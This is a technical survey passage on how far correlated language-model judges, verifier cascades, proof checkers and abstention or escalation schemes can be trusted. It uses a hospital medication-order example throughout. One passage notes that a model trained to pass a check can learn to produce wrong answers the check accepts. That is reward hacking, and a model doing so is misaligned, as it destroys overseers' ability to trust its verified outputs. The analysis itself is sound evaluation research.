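Developers often use several models as judges to grade or classify other models' outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge classified whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

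The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the panel was right 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

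People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the judges' errors were minority opinions. That can't fully explain the result, because it was similar on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses and the right answer is clearer. There the panel was 92.7% accurate but still worth only 1.99 votes.

Using one judge per developer did not help. The seven judges chosen this way were worth 1.93 votes, partly because each developer's best judge failed on the same hard items. Judges from the same developer were only slightly more alike than others, with an average correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.39. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Most of the benefit came from the first few judges, and going from five to nine added only 0.22 of a vote.

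The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were somewhat more diverse, with an average error correlation of 0.21, and were worth 3.51 independent votes. Treating their votes as independent still led to overconfident conclusions. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant result 79% of the time, while a test that counted each comparison once did so 52% of the time. In the same study, two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

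### Is a vote better than the best model?

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, with five from Qwen2.5-VL. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters.

| Questions | Models | Vote | Best single model |
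|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Comparing responses (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Images (VQAv2) | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Images (GQA) | 17 | 64.0% | 64.3% |

The votes on images gave more weight to accurate models, and the other votes counted every model equally. The comparison slightly favours the single best model, because the researchers chose it using the same questions they scored it on. A vote would protect an engineer who has no labelled questions from picking a bad model. But anyone who wants to state a failure rate needs labelled questions anyway, and can use some of them to find the best model.

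Giving each family a single vote is one way to counter the correlation within families. On VQAv2, this raised accuracy from 0% to 26% on the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right but had been outvoted. (The 0% is by definition, since the original vote was wrong on all of these questions.) But it also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on nearly half of all questions, because weak families gained as much influence as strong ones. By these figures, overall accuracy fell by about 0.1 points.

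Bugaud got slightly better results with a compromise that divided each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4 and gave extra weight to families with a strong member. With the division alone, five equal members of one family count as about 2.6 votes. The compromise raised accuracy by 0.17 to 0.31 points on the three benchmarks. The best method was a small classifier that learned from labelled questions which answers to trust, using features such as how many families supported an answer. It reached 66.5% on GQA, about two points above the best single model.

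### Choosing models by their joint errors

The error rate of a vote among three models, A, B and C, follows from how often they fail together. Two or more of them are wrong with probability

P(A and B) + P(A and C) + P(B and C) − 2 P(all three)

where each term is the probability that the named models are all wrong on the same input. This formula needs no independence. Suppose each model is wrong 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the formula gives 0.7%. If each pair fails together on 3% of inputs and all three on 2.5%, it gives 4%, so two extra models have bought an improvement of one percentage point.

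An engineer can estimate all these terms by running every candidate model on the same labelled questions, and can then compare sets of models directly, without summarising their diversity in a single number. A less accurate model can be the better addition. If A is wrong on 4% of orders, a second model that is wrong on 5% may be wrong together with A on 3% of orders, while one that is wrong on 6% may be wrong together with A on only 1%. In a system that sends every disagreement to a pharmacist, pairing A with the less accurate model lets through at most a third as many wrong orders.

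When there are too many candidate sets to compare, the engineer can build a set step by step. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) did this for questions with two possible answers.

1. Start with the model whose answers say most about the right answer, which is normally the most accurate one.
2. For each remaining model, estimate how much its answer would reduce the uncertainty about the right answer for someone who already has the chosen models' answers. The measure of this reduction is conditional mutual information.
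3. Add the model with the largest reduction, and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. For each pattern of answers from the chosen models, look up which answer was right more often in the labelled data, and return that one.

They tested twelve models on medical exam questions converted to true-or-false form. The method's lowest error rate was 16.3%, with five models, compared with 17.0% for choosing the five most accurate models. In the run they describe in detail, the most accurate model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9%, so the five most accurate models were no better than GPT-5-chat alone. The method kept GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose errors were less like those of the two OpenAI models. On general-knowledge questions, the method's error rate with six models was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for choosing by accuracy.

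Pursuing variety for its own sake did not work. A rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised any similarity between answers selected a model with 66% accuracy as the group's second member, and the group's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Good models give similar answers largely because they are right, so penalising similarity also penalises accuracy.

Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far adding models could go. In their statistical model, each answer depends on a hidden score that follows a normal distribution, and the scores of any two models have correlation r. If every model is wrong with probability ε, the error rate of an unlimited number of them approaches

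Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average r for the medical questions was 0.55. With that correlation and an ε of 20%, the error rate can never fall below about 13%. (The correlation between the hidden scores is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so r is not the rho of repeated calls.) This floor depends on the normal distribution being a good description of how the models fail together. It fitted the observed errors well, but medical questions with error rates near 20% are poor evidence about failures of one in 100,000.

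Adding models also makes step 4 harder. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns of answers, and only about 6,700 labelled questions were available for learning the right response to each pattern. In these experiments, the error rate rose again once the set of models grew beyond a moderate size.

The engineer must also correct for luck when searching for the best set, just as when choosing among voting procedures. Twelve candidates form 220 sets of three. If the best set made no errors on 1,000 labelled orders, the corrected 95% upper limit on its error rate would be 0.84%, compared with 0.3% for a set chosen beforehand. To claim a limit of 0.3% for the chosen set, the engineer must test it on another 1,000 labelled orders that weren't used to choose it, and it must make no errors on them.

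## How much reliability does each added verifier buy?

A vote only compares answers with one another, so it can't detect an error that most of the models make. A verifier instead checks each answer on its own and accepts or rejects it. Its true-accept rate t is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its false-accept rate f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

Suppose an answer is right with probability p before the check. It is then right and passes with probability pt, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

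odds that an accepted answer is right = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Aksu works through an example in which p is 55%, or odds of 1.22 to 1. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 4, to 4.89, so 83% of the answers it accepts are right. Lowering the false-accept rate helps more than raising the true-accept rate. Accepting every right answer would raise the multiplier only from 4 to 5, while halving the false-accept rate would raise it to 8.

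### The Odds Law for independent verifiers

The engineer can put several verifiers in a row, an arrangement called a cascade, and return an answer only if all of them accept it. Suppose that the verifiers err independently once we know whether the answer is right. Each one then multiplies the odds by its own ratio, which is Aksu's Odds Law. For k verifiers of the same quality,

odds after k verifiers = p/(1 − p) × (t/f)^k

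In Aksu's example, reliability rises from 55% to 83% after one check, 95.1% after two, 98.7% after three and 99.92% after five. Once errors are rare, each check divides the failure rate by about four, so the number of checks needed grows only logarithmically as the target failure rate falls.

From the same starting point, a majority vote takes far more calls than the verifiers do. With two possible answers and calls that are each right 55% of the time, the vote needs about 950 calls to be right 99.9% of the time. (Aksu's figure of 1,400 comes from a looser bound.) The five verifiers together reject two thirds of the right answers, so the system has to write five or six drafts on average for every one it returns. Each draft takes one call to write and at most five to check, so the total averages at most about 33 calls per returned answer.

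All of this depends on the independence assumption. Aksu also proves that verifiers that all read the same evidence can't together do better than the best single decision based on that evidence. Adding more models that read the hospital's record would therefore not catch the weight entered in pounds.

### Why later checks catch fewer errors

Aksu left partly correlated verifiers as an open problem, and Han offered a theory of them a month later. In Han's model, the false-accept rate f varies from one wrong answer to another. Some wrong answers are easy to spot and others look convincing to every check. A wrong answer with rate f passes k checks with probability f^k, so the share of all wrong answers that pass is the average E[f^k]. If the checks never reject a right answer, the failure rate among returned answers is

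(1 − p) E[f^k] / (p + (1 − p) E[f^k])

An engineer who assumes the verifiers fail independently would estimate E[f^k] by raising the average of f to the power k. That estimate is too low whenever f varies and k is more than 1.

Han's main example starts with half the answers right. The false-accept rate f follows a beta distribution with mean 0.3, and the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, is also 0.3.

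| Checks | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate if correlated | Share of remaining errors that the last check catches, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 70% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 14% |

After five checks, 4.7% of the returned answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% calculated by assuming the checks are independent. After ten checks, the ratio is about 3,000.

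The last column shows why. The first check catches 70% of all wrong answers. The errors it misses are mostly convincing ones, so the second check accepts 51% of them. By the tenth check, nearly all the remaining errors are ones these verifiers are bad at recognising. In this example, doubling the number of checks eventually divides the failure rate by only about three, and it takes 37 checks to reach the 0.24% that the engineer expected from five.

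Han has tested the theory only on synthetic data. In one simulation, Han fitted the model to eight verdicts per wrong answer and predicted 95.4% reliability after five checks; the true figure was 95.3%. So the estimation method works when errors follow the assumed pattern. The simulation doesn't show whether a real verifier's errors follow it, and Han knew of nobody who had measured this correlation for a real pair of generator and verifier.

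### Blind spots

A blind spot is a class of errors that a verifier accepts every time. If a share w of the wrong answers falls in it, E[f^k] cannot drop below w, so the cascade can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most 1/w. With half the answers right and a blind spot covering 10% of the wrong ones, at least 9.1% of the returned answers are wrong however many checks the engineer adds.

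Real blind spots may be much larger than 10% when a model checks its own work. Han cites Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Measuring a verifier's blind spot, the errors it accepts every time, takes many verdicts per error. An error that the verifier accepts 97% of the time is outside the blind spot because enough checks will eventually catch it, but it still passes five checks in a row 86% of the time. Han simulated one verifier that accepted a tenth of errors every time and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. Their data looked nearly identical with five verdicts per error, but Han could tell the two verifiers apart with 50.

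It does help to add a check that misses different errors, such as one that uses another source of evidence. Suppose the hospital's language models have caught every error they can, and 10% of the errors remain. If a comparison with the ward's scales catches nine in ten of those, the failure rate falls from 9.1% to 1.0%, which no number of further model calls could achieve.

The engineer can also skip the theory and measure the cascade as a single verifier. If the cascade rejects all of 299 independently drawn wrong drafts, its false-accept rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, however correlated its checks are. Han stresses that the wrong drafts must be the generator's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent at finding planted mistakes but poor at finding the ones the generator actually makes. If the generator errs on 2% of orders, collecting 299 errors takes about 15,000 drafts,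 all of which a pharmacist has to check.

### Checks that reject right answers

Verifiers also reject some right answers, and the true-accept rate can vary from answer to answer just as the false-accept rate does. A correct but unusual program may look suspicious to every reviewer. Han's rule for both kinds of error is

odds after k checks = p/(1 − p) × E[t^k] / E[f^k]

Han keeps the false-accept rates of the earlier example and adds true-accept rates that average 67%. The first check more than doubles the odds, bringing reliability to 69.0%. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty, whereas the Odds Law predicts nearly 100% after twenty.

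The fall begins with the sixth check, which accepts 76.5% of the right answers that reach it and 77.7% of the wrong ones. In this example, more wrong answers than right ones almost always pass, so most of the answers that survive a long cascade are wrong. Even if a verifier has a good ratio of t to f on average, adding another copy may therefore not help.

Even one check can substantially reduce the number of problems a system solves when there is no second attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a language model that reviews proposed fixes to real software. With a single fix per issue, filtering out fixes the reviewer rated below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. For a safety claim, a rejected fix is much better than a wrong one, but someone still has to deal with the issue.

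### Sampling until a verifier accepts

The obvious response to a rejection is to generate another answer and check that. Suppose each sample on a given question is right with probability p, independently of the others. Let a be the chance that a sample is right and the verifier accepts it, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it at all:

a = pt
s = pt + (1 − p)f

The system returns its first accepted sample. For that to happen on attempt i with a right answer, the first i − 1 samples must all fail the check and the next must be right and pass, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1) a. Adding this up over N attempts gives

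P(the system returns a right answer) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches a/s. More attempts make the system more likely to return something, but an accepted sample is right with probability a/s regardless of which attempt produced it.

The ceiling varies by question and can be very low on hard ones. Suppose a verifier has t = 90% and f = 10%, and half the questions are easy, with 90% of samples right, while the other half are hard, with 1% right. The ceiling is then 98.8% on the easy questions and 8.3% on the hard ones. With one attempt per question, the system returns a wrong answer on 5.5% of questions and no answer on 54%. If it retries until an answer passes, it always returns an answer, but 46% of its answers are wrong because retrying turns most of the harmless rejections into errors.

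False rejections make the returned answers less accurate, even where a system can retry, because they lower t in the formula for a/s. If half the samples are right and f is 10%, the ceiling is 90% when t is 90%, and 82% when t is 45%. This contradicts Han's suggestion that false rejections only add attempts when a system can retry.

### What happens with real tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The verifier was each task's original set of unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A much larger hidden set of tests then determined whether an accepted program was correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and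 it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than single unchecked programs from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Accepted programs were also more likely to be wrong when the system allowed more attempts, because easy tasks pass early and hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, then looked for the number of attempts with the highest total. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. Errors rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, and the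 researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

The same pattern appears in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-mark solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found that 28% of accepted solutions were wrong on problems that needed at most two attempts to get one accepted, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. The paper calls this increase false-positive amplification and describes many of the bad solutions as lucky guesses that reach the right result through broken reasoning. Two language models that re-marked the solutions found far fewer errors, 24% and 13% in the five-to-eight-attempt group. Relying on either model would have underestimated the false-accept rate in that group by a factor of two or more.

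Iyengar reanalysed public data in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted each of 128 MATH problems 10,000 times. At least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but a majority vote was right on only about 43%, so on more than half of the problems the vote failed to select a right answer that the model had produced. With 10,000 attempts, some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. Correlation also slows the search for a right answer. The model's attempts were right 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

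Both studies used models from 2024 (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). Current models would solve most of these tasks on the first attempt, which raises p and with it the ceiling. But a verifier can also miss a larger share of a stronger generator's errors. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

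This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often, because the false-accept rate is a share of wrong programs, not of accepted ones. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass. If every right program passes, 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak one's. The strong model still gives better results, but by less than an engineer would predict from the false-accept rate measured on the weak one. She has to measure that rate again whenever the generator changes.

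Changing the threshold can remove the problem for verifiers that give a score, but not for unit tests, which have no threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so, which is what chance would give.

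### Asking more judges about the same answer

A system can ask several language models to judge an answer and follow the majority, instead of requiring every check to accept. Iyengar tested this with eight judges and answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500 problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. On average a judge accepted 51% of wrong answers, so if the judges had erred independently, no more than about 15% would have been accepted by that many.

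A majority vote amplifies the judges' most common verdict, whether right or wrong. Going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of these rates, t/f, fell slightly from 1.84 to 1.79, so the eight extra calls per answer did not help. On GPQA, however, the majority accepted 7% more of the right answers and 25% fewer of the wrong ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, using nine judge calls instead of one raised the share of questions the system got right by 4.8 percentage points.

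Iyengar's condition for when extra judges help follows from the ceiling. A majority of k judges raises a/s only if it raises t/f, which an engineer can check on a modest set of labelled questions with several verdicts on each answer. SPLIT, Iyengar's planning method based on this idea, uses such a set to divide a fixed budget between generating answers and judging them. On new questions from MATH-500 and GPQA, it came within 0.1 percentage points of the best division. Always using nine judge calls was 1.7 points below the best on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below on GPQA, because it left less money for generating answers.

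### When the verifier is a proof checker

A proof checker is a program that reads a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, then f is zero and the ceiling a/s is 1. An accepted proof is then valid no matter how many attempts the system makes.

Soundness also protects against a generator that has learned what the verifier accepts, because a sound proof checker accepts no wrong proofs. Aksu notes that training a model to pass a check can make the check worthless. The model may find wrong answers that pass as easily as right ones, and the multiplier t/f then falls to 1. This can happen with learned scoring models, and sampling until something passes is a mild version of the same search.

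The length and origin of a proof therefore hardly matter. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. A sceptical mathematician can trust the result without reading those lines, after confirming that the final statement is Fermat's theorem, that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and that the checker works.

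For software, the statement to prove is harder to get right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved the statements in about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. The project also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

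The proofs give a much stronger guarantee than testing. If a fuzz test runs a billion independent random inputs without a crash, the rule of three limits the crash rate to about three in a billion on inputs from that distribution, but it gives no limit when an attacker chooses the input. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The guarantee holds for each input separately, so it needs no assumption about independence, exchangeability or the operational profile.

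The proofs are also narrow in scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A library could still return the wrong number without violating the guarantee, which also doesn't cover programs that call the library in other ways.

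Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that models can write proofs easily, the hard part is choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work at a company that sells formal verification, but others in the field are cautious for similar reasons. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that some properties can't be stated in a given tool. TLA+ describes how a system moves from one state to the next, and its formulas are true or false of a single run. Such a formula can't express a failure rate, which is a property of many runs.

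The hospital could prove that its ordinary code never sends an order whose dose exceeds the limit for the weight on the record. That proof would still hold for the order based on a weight in pounds, so it would not prevent that overdose. The hospital also could not prove that a draft names the drug the doctor meant, because there is no formal definition of what a dictated note means. To estimate these remaining risks, it has to return to testing, by having a pharmacist check randomly chosen orders against both the patient and the record.

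## What can be guaranteed when a system may abstain or escalate?

A system that retries until a verifier accepts will eventually answer every question, including those it usually gets wrong. In selective answering, the system gives each answer a confidence score, such as the share of votes the answer won or the probability the model assigned to it. It returns the answer if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or escalates the case to a stronger model or a person.

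Suppose the example hospital's system answers 600 of 1,000 orders, gets 5 of those wrong, and leaves the other 400 to a pharmacist. The share answered is 60%, which researchers usually call "coverage", although that term has another meaning in conformal prediction. The error rate is 5/600, or 0.83%, among answered orders and 5/1,000, or 0.5%, over all orders.

The error rate over all orders is the fraction of orders answered multiplied by the error rate among answered orders, so it can be low just because the system rarely answers. A system that answers 1% of orders and gets half of those wrong also has an error rate of 0.5% over all orders. A nurse holding an order that the system answered needs to know the error rate among answered orders. Neither error rate includes the pharmacist's mistakes on the other 400.

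### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

Suppose the engineer wants at most 2% of answered orders to be wrong, with 95% confidence. She has 1,000 labelled orders and chooses four candidate thresholds before looking at the results. For each threshold, she computes Clopper–Pearson limits on the error rate, which apply because the orders that pass a fixed threshold are a random sample of all orders that would pass it.

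| Lowest score answered | Orders answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit | 98.75% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 5 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 9 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 850 | 15 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

If she went by the observed error rate alone, she would choose a threshold of 0.70 and answer 85% of orders, but the true error rate at that threshold could well be above 2%.

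Testing several thresholds, like testing several conformal settings, makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the four thresholds, so each limit must hold with 98.75% confidence. With this correction, only the 0.95 threshold passes.

Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. It tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 95% confidence level, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.80 fails, so she uses 0.90 and answers 60% of orders. She can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

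The sequence must not start with too strict a threshold, because showing an error rate of at most 2% takes at least 149 answered orders, even if none is wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) starts from several thresholds and divides the permitted failure probability among them. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) points out, the method uses it only to rank cases. A bad score makes the system answer fewer cases but doesn't invalidate the limit on the error rate.

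The 2% is still an average over all answered orders. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 added 200 orders, of which 4 were wrong. In the sample, the error rate was therefore 2% among these least certain answers, compared with 0.8% among all answered orders.

Methods that guarantee the error rate only on average over calibration sets also need a carefully chosen threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which a published rule exceeds its target error rate. The rule takes the loosest threshold at which errors on the calibration data look acceptable. Conformal risk control in its usual form requires a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens, but the error rate among answered cases can fall when a looser threshold lets through more correct answers.

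Their remedy starts from a threshold already known to be safe and limits how far the search can go beyond it. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and the engineer knows a threshold that answers half of all cases with a 4% error rate. With 1,000 calibration cases, one version of the method lets the search add at most 33 of them to those the safe threshold already answers.

### Escalating to a stronger model

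An escalation cascade starts with a cheap model, and each model passes its low-confidence cases to a more expensive one. The cascade releases an answer as soon as one model's confidence is high enough, whereas a cascade of verifiers releases an answer only if every check accepts it.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a method that later work has built on. Its system used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. It started with Mistral-7B, escalated to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 when the previous model was not confident, and abstained if none of the three was confident. To measure a model's confidence, the system simulated different annotators by showing the model examples of their choices, then averaged the model's predictions across the simulated annotators.

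They set each model's threshold by fixed-sequence testing on the calibration cases that the earlier models had passed on, and divided the permitted 10% chance of failure equally among the three models. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the models' rates on the cases they answer. If every model meets the target, so does the cascade. (The proof treats the cases left for the second model as a fresh sample, although the same data determined the first threshold. Testing the finished cascade on new cases would remove that doubt.)

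The cascade was tested on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement with people. It answered 56% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of splits. GPT-4 alone, with the loosest threshold that kept observed disagreement below 10%, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. This share should be roughly half, because the observed disagreement rate is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it.

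### Looking something up before abstaining

A second stage can also be the same model with more evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a model judged whether an answer to a factual question was correct. If the judgment was too uncertain, the model judged again with three web search results in its prompt, and it abstained if the second judgment was also too uncertain. The study covered four judges and four sets of 2,000 questions, calibrating on a random half of each set and repeating this over 100 splits.

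When Qwen3-8B both answered and judged under a 20% error target, the second stage raised the share of cases judged from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA. At a 5% target, no judge handled more than 21% of cases in the main experiments. A confidence score trained to predict whether the verdict was right sometimes did better, raising the share of PopQA cases that Qwen3-8B judged from 0% to 71%.

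These figures come from searching every pair of thresholds for the one that allowed the most cases to be judged, without correcting for the search. With a Bonferroni correction, the share of cases judged fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues prefer the uncorrected version because its average error rate stayed below the target, but an average over splits cannot show that the target held in 95% of them, as the guarantee requires. The correction is very conservative because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases. An engineer could avoid the correction by choosing the pair on one part of the data and testing only that pair on the rest.

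### Making a shortlist first

Choosing the best of many candidates is harder than choosing between two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, split the task into two steps. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that contains the candidate people prefer with probability at least 1 − α. The system then picks one candidate if its lead in confidence is large enough, and abstains otherwise. The threshold for this lead keeps the error rate at or below ε among answered cases in which the shortlist contains the preferred candidate. The combined claim is that an answer agrees with people with probability at least

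(1 − ε)(1 − α)

which is 81% if both are 10%.

Multiplying the two figures requires an assumption about where shortlist misses occur, though it doesn't require independent errors. The 10% limit on misses applies to all cases, but the system answers only some of them. If it answers 40% of cases and all the misses are among those, up to a quarter of its answers come from a shortlist without the preferred candidate, and the bound drops to 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%. Li and colleagues therefore assume that misses become rarer as confidence rises, and their data support this.

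With ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the two-step method answered 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the dataset, and met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of splits. The one-step version answered 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits. On summaries, five cascades built from two-step judges answered 74% to 81% of cases, while GPT-OSS-120B alone answered 70%.

The comparison of success rates is questionable, however, because the one-step version uses fixed-sequence testing, which should remain valid even with a poor confidence score. The published figures are also inconsistent. On summaries, the one-step version's agreement averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so at most about one split in six can fall below 81%, but the reported failure rate is nearly one in four.

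### Dividing a risk budget between stages

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, bound the error rate over all queries instead. At most one stage answers a given query, so the stages' contributions to this rate add up exactly. An engineer can therefore set a total budget α and give each stage a part of it:

α_k = α × w_k / Σ_j w_j

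The weight w_k can favour stages that are cheap to run, that few queries reach, or that make more errors. One set of data produces candidate budgets and thresholds, and another picks the most cost-efficient candidate. The engineer then runs the finished cascade on new cases for each stage. If stage k releases m wrong answers on n cases, it passes when (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α_k, and the cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. On MMLU, with a total budget of 45% and weights based on cost, all three stages passed:

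| Stage | Budget | Wrong answers released | (m + 1)/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.3% | 81 of 318 | 25.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 13.2% | 40 of 318 | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.5% | 7 of 384 | 2.1% |

With a budget of 30%, a newly selected cascade failed because the first two stages exceeded their shares of it. Separate budgets show which stage caused the failure, but they can reject a cascade whose total is acceptable. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the three stages' contributions totaled 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the last stage made one more error than allowed.

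A 45% budget is far from any safety target, and the experiments are weak evidence for these cascades. GLM-4-9B alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on all three datasets. On MMLU, the certification cases imply an error rate of about 40%, but the rate on the 300 test questions was 17%. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the certification cases and test questions were exchangeable, so they probably weren't.

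The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in fallback answers. If no stage is confident, the cascade returns its most confident answer, which is not counted as an error even if it is wrong. The same applies to every answer from the fallback system that takes over when certification fails, so a cascade that always failed certification would satisfy the guarantee however bad that system was. The cascade's own fallback was rare in these experiments (3 of 300 queries on GSM8K and none on the other two datasets). Sun and colleagues leave the control of fallback errors to future work.

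### What happens to the correlation

Once the engineer has fixed the models, prompts and thresholds, she can test the whole cascade as one policy, just as she can test a whole vote. None of these guarantees requires multiplying the stages' error rates, because the count of wrong answers already includes those that result when two models fail together. A Clopper–Pearson limit requires labelled cases drawn independently from real use, while a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets requires only exchangeable cases.

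Correlation instead reduces the share of cases the system can answer. Suppose the hospital's first model answers 600 of 1,000 orders with 5 errors, as before, and a stronger model would get 10 of the 1,000 wrong. If the stronger model's errors are unrelated to which orders the first model escalates, about 4 of them fall among the 400 escalated orders. The cascade can then answer all 1,000 orders with 9 errors and an upper limit of 1.6% on the error rate, which meets the 2% target. If all 10 errors fall among the escalated orders, the total is 15 errors and the limit rises to 2.3%, so the stronger model has to leave some orders to the pharmacist.

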